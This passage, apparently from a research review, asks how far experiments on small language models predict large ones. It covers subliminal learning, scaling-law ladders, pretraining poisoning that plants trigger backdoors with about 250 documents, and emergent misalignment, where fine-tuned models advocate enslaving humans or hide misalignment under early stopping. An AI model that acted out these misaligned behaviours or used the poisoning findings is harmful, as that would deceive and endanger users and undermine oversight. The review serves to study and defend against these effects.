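Tang and colleagues tested the theorem's condition by varying what teacher and student shared, using versions of that small model, Pythia-160M. They measured how likely each student was to name the teacher's favourite animal, and compared the result with that of control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

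| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial random weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial random weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Only the top row meets the theorem's condition, because the condition applies to the weights at the start of fine-tuning, after pretraining has changed them. The effect is by far the strongest in that row. In OLMo, a second family of models, the median gain was 9.6 points when the student started from the same model as the teacher and between 2.1 and 3.4 points otherwise. Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which students were trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference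 for cats. A student from the same Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, compared with a few percent for a Llama student, but each setting was run only once.

These results show that transfer does not require a shared starting point, although *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it does. They are consistent with the theorem, which gives a condition under which transfer should happen but does not cover other cases. Transfer can also happen by other routes. When Tang and colleagues let students learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, teacher-student pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage over pairs from different models. Those probabilities include the ones for animal names, and removing the names in further tests sharply reduced the transfer.

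Different features of the training data may also carry the trait in small and large models. Tang and colleagues generated random sequences that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. These sequences still transmitted 40 to 92% of the preference in Pythia-160M and 5 to 36% in OLMo. When earlier researchers shuffled a teacher's numbers in experiments with larger chat models, most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that order matters more in those models.

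The developer of a frontier model can check the theorem's condition by looking up in its own records whether the model that wrote the training data and the model that will learn from it started from the same weights. If the bad medical adviser wrote some harmless-looking data, the theorem would give a specific reason to worry about fine-tuning another copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on it, but not about fine-tuning GPT-4o on it.

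### Why some mechanisms carried over

Gradient descent in the prompt and subliminal learning both began with a proof and a toy network that behaved as the proof predicted. The proof about gradient descent shows that suitable weights exist, so it applies to a language model only if pretraining produces them. The proof about subliminal learning, however, covers any weights, as long as teacher and student share them. It is a universality argument whose condition people can check, unlike the preferred frame of reference that Unruh and Schützhold's argument depends on. Researchers have so far confirmed gradient descent in the prompt only as a possibility. For subliminal learning, experiments have confirmed the prediction about where the effect is strongest, but the theorem did not predict the steering vector, which researchers found by studying language models.

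No theorem connects the toy adder to GPT-J. The helix counts as a confirmed mechanism because Kantamneni and Tegmark intervened in GPT-J itself. Interventions also showed that researchers had overstated the role of induction heads. In both cases, the toy network mainly contributed a hypothesis precise enough to test. Without the Clock, researchers might not have thought to look for circles in a model that adds ordinary numbers.

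Four cases are too few to estimate how often mechanisms carry over, especially since people are more likely to follow up toy results that look promising. Most of the language models in these tests were small by current standards, with 13 billion parameters or fewer. The balance between induction heads and function vector heads shifted between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and it may keep shifting in larger models.

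## Small training runs used to predict large ones

When a result might change with model size, researchers can measure it at several sizes. Proxy models make this possible because, unlike toy networks, they are trained with the large model's recipe. Researchers train a series of them in increasing sizes, often called a ladder, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the large model's size. If they can afford to, they then train the large model and compare its result with the prediction.

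### Predicting the loss

Developers mostly use ladders to predict the loss. The usual formula for a model with $p$ parameters, trained on $d$ tokens of text, is

$$L(p,d) = L_0 + \frac{A}{p^{\nu}} + \frac{B}{d^{\mu}},$$

where $L_0$ is again the part that training cannot remove, and researchers estimate the other constants from small runs. The computing power $C$ that training needs is roughly proportional to $p$ times $d$. If developers always divide it between size and data in the best way, the formula reduces to a curve in $C$ alone. Microsoft's curve for the family that includes its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, which Bu and colleagues used in their forecast, is

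$$L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428\left(\frac{C}{10^{22}}\right)^{-0.177}.$$

Each tenfold increase in computing power shrinks the second term by about a third, so going from $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ lowers the loss from 1.12 to 0.89. The loss cannot fall below 0.696.

A prediction is most convincing when researchers make it before they train the large model. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports such a test on neural networks for particle physics. The researchers fitted a formula to small runs, then trained five models with up to 113 times the computing power of the largest run in the fit. All five losses were within 1% of the prediction. For language models, König and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxy models trained with a thousandth of the computing power.

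These forecasts estimate how well one recipe will do, whereas a hypothesis about training is usually about the effect of changing the recipe. If each forecast can be off by 0.3% and two recipes differ by 0.2%, the forecasts may rank the recipes in the wrong order unless the two forecast errors are in the same direction.

### Why small runs cannot vouch for themselves

Besides internal, external and construct validity, König and colleagues ask whether an experiment has statistical validity, meaning that its result is not an accident of a few noisy runs. Proxy models do well on this, because small runs take little enough compute to repeat. They also do well on internal validity, because experimenters can train models that are identical except for the change, which is impossible for someone comparing models that others have released. Construct validity is rarely a problem, because experimenters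 make the actual change they want to study.

The weak point is external validity, because a proxy run can predict a large one only if the effect stays the same or changes predictably with size. König and colleagues stress that researchers cannot establish this from proxy runs alone and have to train larger models to check. In their view, people who call a pattern a "scaling law" are usually claiming that it continues to larger sizes, which small runs do not prove.

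*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used small models to compare two transformer designs. Transformers include normalisation steps, which keep the numbers inside the network in a manageable range and can go before or after each block of computation. The researchers fitted curves for both designs to models with 4 million and 34 million parameters, then checked the curves on models with 134 million. When they let each design have its own $L_0$, putting the steps after each block appeared to become better at sizes beyond any they had tested. When they assumed the same $L_0$ for both, putting the steps before each block stayed better. The two kinds of fit did about equally well on the 134-million-parameter models, so that check could not show which assumption was right. The researchers chose to put the steps before each block, which worked better at the sizes they had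 tested and was easier to tune. The field had already taken years to settle on the same design.

Small training runs can confirm a claim about a larger model in the relevance sense, meaning that they can make the claim more probable. If results from the smaller models in a series correctly predict those of the largest, the pattern is more likely to hold for a somewhat larger model too. They are much weaker evidence about a model a thousand times larger.

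### Badly tuned ladders

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more computing power should increase model size much faster than the amount of training data. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. In the meantime, developers had trained a generation of language models on too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters and whether to tune the training settings separately at each size.

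Lourie and colleagues think tuning matters most. They trained models at each size with randomly chosen hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training, such as the learning rate. They saw no scaling law with four combinations per size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries only a few combinations may therefore mistake the effects of poor tuning for the effects of size.

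The choice of curve also matters. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), researchers fitted curves to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to predict results for models with up to 12 billion. A curve without an $L_0$ term was off by about 22% on average. Adding the term cut the error to 6% for models trained on one version of the data and 10% for those trained on another.

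### Carrying over a learning rate

Developers sometimes use small runs to choose a good setting, such as the learning rate, rather than to make a forecast. A learning rate that is too low wastes computing power, and one that is too high makes training unstable. Trying twenty learning rates on a frontier model would be too expensive, but the best rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that in one simple network the best rate shifted by about a factor of ten as the layers grew from 256 units wide to 8,192.

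The paper's solution is maximal update parametrisation, or μP, a set of rules for scaling each layer's initial weights and learning rate with width. The paper's example is a sum of $n$ random numbers, each typically about 1 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. The total is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ in size. To bring it back to about 1, we multiply it by $c = 0.1$ when $n$ is 100, but by $c = 0.01$ when $n$ is 10,000. If we used 0.1 for the larger sum, we would get about 10. If we write $c = \alpha/\sqrt{n}$, the right value of $\alpha$ is 1 in both cases. Similarly, μP rewrites a network's settings so that one training step changes the activity in each layer by about the same amount at any width. The best learning rate should then stay roughly the same as the network gets wider.

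"Tensor Programs V" describes muTransfer, the nearest thing in language model training to Froude's rule for model ships, because it specifies what to hold fixed. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as pretraining. The settings were clearly good, but they may not have been the best, because the researchers did not look for better ones at full size.

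The theory is less well established than the practice. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate approaches a fixed value above zero as width grows. The proof covers only linear networks, while the networks used in practice are nonlinear. Kalra and Barkeshli point out in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) that the derivation of μP assumes a fixed amount of data and few training steps relative to the network's width. Real training runs have many steps, and developers usually train larger models on more data.

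To find out why μP works anyway, Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of its four differences from the standard method. Nearly all of the benefit came from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which converts tokens into lists of numbers. So a universality argument with false assumptions can still lead researchers to a rule that works, perhaps for a different reason than they expected.

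This makes it hard to know where the rule will stop working. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that the best learning rate did not carry over in one transformer variant until researchers worked out new rules for it. It also notes disagreement about whether learning rates carry over when a network gets deeper instead of wider. A developer with a new design would benefit from testing the rule at a few sizes first. Mistakes tend to matter less in larger models, because more settings work well.

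### Choosing training data

Developers also use small models to decide what text to train a large one on. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They then ranked the recipes by how well the 150-million-parameter models did on ten tests. In about 80% of pairs, the higher-ranked recipe was also better at 1 billion parameters, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

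Eight methods of fitting curves across several model sizes did no better than using a single size with the same computing power. This is surprising, because only a method that uses several sizes can predict that one recipe will overtake another. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the recipes' trends cross, but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. For some recipes, scores on most tests had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points across repeated runs of the billion-parameter model.

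*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identifies another problem. Researchers usually train every small model with the same settings to make the comparison fair, but developers later tune the large model to suit the data they have chosen. In one experiment, a slightly higher learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of a dataset that differed in how strictly the researchers had removed repeated text.

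They explain this with a single training step. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $g$ the direction in which the training data pushes the weights, and $g_{\text{val}}$ and $H$ the slope and curvature of the loss on the text used for testing. The step changes that loss by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top}Hg.$$

Suppose training on dataset A changes the loss by $-\eta + 5\eta^2$ and training on dataset B changes it by $-0.8\eta + \eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, A is better because it lowers the loss by 0.0095, compared with 0.0079 for B. At 0.1, B is better because it lowers the loss by 0.07, compared with 0.05 for A. At very low learning rates the squared term hardly matters, and the ranking depends only on how well the training data matches the test text.

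Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with learning rates ten to a hundred times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 data recipes, tuning the large models separately for each one. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 with ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 with very low ones (1 would mean identical rankings).

Small models became better guides to large ones when researchers trained them with a learning rate lower than anyone would use for a frontier model. This complicates Nappo and Cangiotti's advice to make the source as similar as possible to the target. Similarity matters in the respects that determine the ranking. But the largest models in both studies had only about a billion parameters, so neither study shows whether the rankings hold for a frontier model.

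Results can fail to carry over even between models of the same size if their training recipes differ. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues collected 2,653 experiments on training and running models, and tried to predict the results of changes to one recipe from experiments on others. Variants of an optimiser called Muon had mostly helped with other recipes, so a simple statistical method predicted that one variant would improve a small model called Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte. The variant made Nanochat worse by 0.036, because Nanochat's recipe already used Muon.

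### Test scores and sudden abilities

People care about loss mainly because models with a lower loss tend to be more capable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, went up and down, were noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. The pattern could also depend on experimental details. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used some of the same training data but a different number of answer choices.

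Loss predicts abilities better when the training data stays the same. Models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities if they have the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. Loss is therefore much more reliable for comparing two network designs than for comparing two datasets. For the same reason, a ladder of models trained on one dataset may not reliably predict how a model trained on another will perform. König and colleagues cite several reports that scaling laws hold only if the mix of pretraining data doesn't change.

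Some abilities seem to appear only above a certain model size, and researchers cannot use smaller models to predict when this will happen or what will affect it. But sometimes a different measurement makes the small models useful. In *DataDecide*, the small models failed almost every problem on two programming tests, so researchers could not tell from their scores which training data was better. Magnusson and colleagues then measured the probability the models gave to the correct answers, and could use it to predict which data was better for the large model about 80% of the time. This method did not work on two mathematics tests.

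A similar check might be useful for misbehaviour. Even if Haseeb and Tahir's grader had found no misaligned answers from a smaller model, the bad medical advice could still have made such answers more probable, and a researcher could measure that increase.

### Poisoned documents

Most ladders are used to predict how capable a model will be. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used a ladder to test a causal hypothesis about a fault called a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Attackers might plant a backdoor by getting documents into a model's pretraining data. Earlier research had assumed that they would need to control a fixed percentage of that data, which would make larger models harder to attack, since developers train them on more text.

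Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

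This is strong evidence because the two hypotheses made such different predictions. It refutes the fixed-percentage hypothesis for this backdoor over a 22-fold range of model sizes. The required number of documents may still vary with size, since the true threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250 at each size, but it grew at most 2.5-fold over the range. If it kept growing at that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would need less than four times as many documents as the 13-billion-parameter one, while a fixed percentage would require about 77 times as many. This is a good reason to doubt that size alone will protect larger models, unless something changes above 13 billion parameters.

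More clean text could dilute the poison, while larger models learn more from each example, and the balance between these two effects might change. Souly and colleagues mostly used 20 tokens per parameter, but Magnusson and colleagues consider 100 more typical of current practice. Halving or doubling the clean text made little difference in the two smaller models, but that doesn't cover a fivefold increase.

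The result also concerns a very simple behaviour, and the researchers say that more complex ones might need more data. It therefore provides little evidence about how much bad medical advice in the pretraining data would make a model harmful on other subjects without a trigger.

They also did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests that this stage can change how an effect depends on size. In that study, a fixed percentage of the data was poisoned text that made models favour one named entity over another. The effect on base models was roughly the same at every size. After the same instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

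## Fine-tuning experiments on emergent misalignment, from small models to large

The bad medical adviser is an example of emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Researchers have produced it in models of very different sizes, including GPT-4o, one of the leading models at the time. This makes it an unusually good case for checking what we can learn about large models from small ones.

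### Insecure code in GPT-4o

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The answers never mentioned the flaw. On new programming tasks, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also told people that AIs should enslave humans, gave illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the fine-tuned model's answers to eight selected questions unrelated to code and rated 20% of them misaligned. The original model gave no misaligned answers.

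Betley and colleagues compared this model with three control groups, none of which became misaligned in a similar way:

- **Secure code.** These models had almost the same training, but the code was sound. Fine-tuning in general, or fine-tuning on code, therefore does not explain the result.
- **Insecure code that the user asked for.** Here the flawed code was the same, but the user had requested it, for instance for teaching. So flawed code alone is not enough to cause the effect.
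- **Jailbroken models.** These had learned to comply with harmful requests. They complied, but did not volunteer harmful answers to innocent questions, so the effect is not just a loss of the habit of refusing. When Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment for *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the insecure-code model still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the original.

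The second control is the hardest to interpret because it fits two explanations. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers, which is malicious only if the user didn't ask for flaws. One of the journal's referees offered a simpler explanation in the *Peer Review File*. In this reading, a request that mentions teaching is a strong harmless cue, which may override the generalisation without the model inferring anyone's intent.

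### The effect in much smaller models

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues tried to produce the effect more cleanly, because models trained on insecure code often gave incoherent answers. They created three new datasets, one each of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Haseeb and Tahir later took their training data from the same source. Betley and colleagues report that the three datasets produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and that the effect appeared in Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

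Turner and colleagues also found that a very small change to the weights was enough. A layer of a network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. Instead of adjusting all of $W$, they froze it and trained a rank-one adapter, which changes the layer's output to

$$Wx + s\,(a \cdot x)\,b,$$

where $s$ is a fixed number and training adjusts only the vectors $a$ and $b$. The adapter can do just one thing, which is to add the pattern $b$ to the output, more strongly the more the input resembles $a$. If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. It seems unlikely that so few numbers could teach a model many separate kinds of harmful behaviour. More probably, the model could already produce them, and the adapter made them more likely.

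Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same kind of adapter. Turner and colleagues had seen the adapter's direction turn sharply during training, a proposed internal sign of the effect, but in the later experiments such turns did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

### Two models out of twelve

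Schreiber and Goldstein's results look very different. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code, and collected over a million answers. Their main test was a set of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if it scored significantly worse after training on insecure code than on secure code.

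Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, met this standard in both training runs. Three others met it in one run. The effect tended to be more severe in larger models (r = 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). This correlation was calculated from 13 models, including GPT-4o, whose size was estimated by outsiders. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two most affected models may account for much of the correlation.

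They also argue that the effect comes from training for too long. In each affected run, they looked for the last saved version of the model that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In five of the seven runs, this version had already learned at least 90% of the insecure-coding skill, so a developer could have stopped there and kept most of the skill without measurable misalignment.

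A model can show no measurable misalignment and still not be aligned, though. Schreiber and Goldstein gave two of these early-stopped models instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, much closer to the secure-code version (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%). But under several such instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave them 43 to 48% of the time, close to its fully trained version (52 to 53%) and far above its secure-code version (21 to 27%). Stopping early seems to have hidden much of Qwen3-235B's misalignment rather than prevented it.

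### Why the studies disagree

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched from insecure code to reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned on the same test, including the one with 4 billion parameters. Their experiments are therefore consistent with the finding that bad advice affects small models. Stopping training early also no longer worked, because the last safe version came, on average, after only 39% of the improvement in training loss, and no model had a safe version after 90%. "Overtrained, not misaligned" is a reasonable summary of the code experiments but not of the medical ones.

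One explanation is that reckless medical advice is closer to the test, which asks about harm and human safety. The test may therefore have partly measured what the models were trained to do, rather than how far it spread to other subjects. The form of the data matters too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote training examples without changing their content, turning advice into code and code into advice. The advice versions had the stronger effect, and the change of format cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Insecure code is thus a weak way to produce misalignment in answers to ordinary questions, and its effect may be visible only in larger models.

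The rate of misaligned answers also depends heavily on the choice of questions. Betley's team picked its eight questions partly because they produced interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein note that GPT-4o's rate was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. One referee pointed out that the rate on the 48 questions was around 3% or less for every other model.

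Measured misalignment rates also depend on the grader. In Schreiber and Goldstein's repetition of the GPT-4o experiment, only 7.5% of answers to the original eight questions counted as misaligned, well below the original 20%. A different grader alone could produce a gap of that size. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, regraded one set of answers and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the grading model and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless but odd data, such as unpopular tastes in music and art, and about 5% of its coherent answers were misaligned. A rate of a few per cent in a small model is therefore weak evidence that harmful content in the training data caused the misalignment.

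A significance test can also miss a real effect, so the seven models with no significant effect may still have had one. For example, suppose a model gives 10% misaligned completions after training on secure code and 12% after training on insecure code. With 720 completions from each version, a standard test would miss the difference about three times in four.

Training length is harder to compare. Schreiber and Goldstein trained on 5,400 examples in 43 large updates, while Haseeb and Tahir trained on slightly more examples in 397 small ones. Misalignment probably depends on how thoroughly a model learns the bad examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment generally increased as the loss on the training data fell. Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate separately for each model by a rule of thumb, and when they cut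 GPT-4o's to 3% of the default, 76.5% of its misalignment disappeared. Some of the differences they attribute to size could therefore come from how well the learning rate suited each model. Comparing models at equal training loss would be fairer, though nobody has shown that training loss is the right quantity to hold fixed, in the way that Froude identified the right one for ships.

Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping training early would help, and the two teams again used different measures. Besides grading answers, Betley's team tracked the probability that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model assigned to misaligned answers. On this measure, models trained on secure and insecure code began to diverge after about 40 of more than 300 updates, while their coding was still changing. Because it detects small changes in probability, it will naturally put the start of misalignment earlier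 than a measure that requires a significant difference in graded answers.

### Whether larger models are more susceptible

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, removed many of these differences by training eight open models on 13 datasets with the same procedure. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. If $r$ is how often a model showed a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ how often it did so afterwards, their score is

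$$\frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

the fraction of the remaining room for getting worse that fine-tuning used up. A model that went from deceiving in 50% of cases to deceiving in 75% would score 0.5.

Average scores showed no clear relation to model size, ranging from 0.565 for a 14-billion-parameter model to 0.001 for a 27-billion-parameter one. Within the Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model (0.236) was slightly more susceptible than the 32-billion-parameter one (0.197).

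| Study | Models compared | Fine-tuning data | Relation to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | OpenAI chat models | Insecure code | Nearly absent in weaker models, about 20% in GPT-4o, about 50% in GPT-4.1 |
| Turner and colleagues | 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, three families | Bad advice | Increases with size, except in the Gemma family |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 4 to 671 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o | Insecure code; medical advice | r = 0.67 for code, 0.90 for medical advice |
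| Domingues and colleagues | 4 to 70 billion parameters | 13 datasets | No clear relation |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The largest model that Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion parameters, while the correlation in Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments depends on models with more than 200 billion. Size may have little effect up to 70 billion parameters but a large one beyond that. Among smaller models, differences in family, age and earlier training could easily outweigh the effect of size.

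None of the studies isolates size, however. That would require fine-tuning models of different sizes that shared the same pretraining recipe and later training. GPT-4.1 is newer than GPT-4o as well as more capable, and DeepSeek-V3.1 differs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama in many ways besides size. The evidence so far makes it somewhat more likely that very large models are more susceptible to emergent misalignment, and it gives developers no reason to expect size to protect a model.

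### How far the mechanism is shared

If the same internal change causes misalignment in many models, a small model can teach us more about a large one. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported encouraging evidence of this in 2025. They took the difference between a fine-tuned model's average internal activity during misaligned answers and during aligned ones, which gives a direction in the space of possible activity. Models trained on different bad datasets had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated).

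Li and colleagues found that this agreement has limits. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction increased it to 15.3%. So two misaligned copies of one model can differ internally if their training data had different formats.

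Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared attention heads rather than a shared direction. They trained three copies of their small Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 heads in each copy by how far the head moved the original model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, compared with about 0.001 expected by chance. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model, and did the same with randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

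| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads contribute to the misbehaviour, although they account for less than half of it in the medical model. The three shared heads are also partly interchangeable between models. When Haseeb and Tahir copied these heads' output from one model into another, the copied output restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' usual effect on the second model's preference for harmful answers.

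But all three copies inherited their heads from the same original model, so their shared origin could explain the match. All three were also trained on advice, the format in which Soligo's directions agree. A copy trained on insecure code would be a harder test, and a different base model would be harder still.

A more general regularity may have a better chance of carrying over to large models. Before any fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They reported the best layer for each combination, which makes the correlation look stronger, but the pattern appeared in many layers. Models that they had only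 instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern, which counts against the popular idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model to an evil character.

Zhang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, fine-tuning changed the internal activity for test prompts in much the same directions as for training prompts. They also tried many learning-rate schedules to teach one of the models to give risky financial advice without the wider harm, but none worked. On the larger sets of questions, a model that had learned the training data better than another scored at most about five points out of 100 better.

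Together these results suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's answers to a whole neighbourhood of prompts, and that the model's earlier training determines which prompts are neighbours. A claim like this could be part of the $X$ that the Bayesian argument needs, because it does not refer to particular heads or layers. It can also be checked in a large model, because a developer can measure the distances before fine-tuning. But the link between distance and harm has so far been found only in models with between 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, far too narrow a range to establish that size makes no difference.

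### Possibility, mechanism and forecast

It is now beyond reasonable doubt that narrow fine-tuning *can* make a language model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues experimented on GPT-4o directly, so the conclusion required no extrapolation for that model. Other researchers have since reported the effect in a developer's own reinforcement learning. The effect also appears in small models, which shows that it doesn't depend on great size or on one company's methods.

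Claims about the mechanism have moderate support within one base model and one format of training data, and much less beyond that. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found an internal feature in GPT-4o, called a "toxic persona", that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthened. This fits the general idea that fine-tuning makes existing bad behaviour more likely, but it does not show that GPT-4o has anything corresponding to Haseeb and Tahir's three heads.

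There is almost no support for forecasting a large model's misalignment rate from a small model's, so nobody could responsibly take the medical adviser's 26.8% as a prediction for a frontier model. Even for a single model, the rate can change several-fold with the questions or the grader. A single rate also doesn't show what kind of misbehaviour to expect. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions, and in 68% of the pairs, the scores for at least one kind of behaviour differed by more than 0.2.

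### What a null result would have meant

Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in GPT-4o in February 2025, and researchers later reproduced it in half-billion-parameter models. If a cautious researcher had first tried insecure code on small open models, they might well have concluded that GPT-4o was safe to train on it. None of the six models below 70 billion parameters that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on such code showed a consistent effect.

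How far a null result in small models would have misled a researcher about GPT-4o depends on what they assumed about model size. Suppose they were initially 50% confident that GPT-4o would become misaligned, and thought that if it would not, small models would show no effect 95% of the time. If they also assumed that size hardly matters, they might have expected small models to show no effect only 10% of the time when GPT-4o was susceptible. The null result would then have cut their confidence to about 10%. If they had instead allowed that the effect might appear only in large models, and raised that 10% to 80%, their confidence would have fallen only to about 46%. Under these second assumptions, a positive result in small models would have raised their confidence to 80%, so finding the effect would have been much more informative than not finding it.

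Small models can also show no misalignment for reasons unrelated to size. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of Python code, misalignment appeared in models that had seemed unaffected by training on insecure code. Domingues and colleagues found no misaligned answers to the original eight questions after training on insecure code, averaged over their eight models, yet the same models had become more discriminatory. The 27-billion-parameter model that scored 0.001 has an unusual design, and their adapters reached the attention components of only 16 of its 64 layers, so the training may not have changed the parts that mattered.

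A null result is more informative if the researcher can show that the experiment would have detected the effect. One way is to train the same small model on data known to produce the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein's 4-billion-parameter model passed their test after training on insecure code but failed it after training on medical advice, so its good result with code cannot mean that small models are immune. Another way is to measure the probability of misaligned answers, as Betley and colleagues did. If that probability had been rising steadily across a series of small models, a cautious researcher would have had reason to expect misalignment in GPT-4o even though every small model still behaved well.

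## How the way a test model is made affects what it shows

Researchers made almost all the misaligned models in these experiments by taking a finished chat model and training it further on a few thousand examples of a single kind. A fault in a frontier model is more likely to come from a small part of a huge and varied dataset, or from a reward that its developers gave for the wrong thing. So even a developer who can experiment on the frontier model itself has to ask whether a fault installed by fine-tuning is the same as one that arises in ordinary training.

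König and colleagues call fine-tuning a proxy treatment when it stands in for a change to the pretraining data. In their privacy example, fine-tuning overstates how much private text a model retains from pretraining. This is a failure of construct validity, so experimenting on the right model at its full size would not fix it. A developer who believes the inflated figure may sacrifice performance for protection the model doesn't need.

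The bad medical adviser is also unusual because every example in its fine-tuning data was bad medical advice. Several studies suggest that training on such uniform data changes a model in ways that ordinary training does not.

### Traces of narrow training

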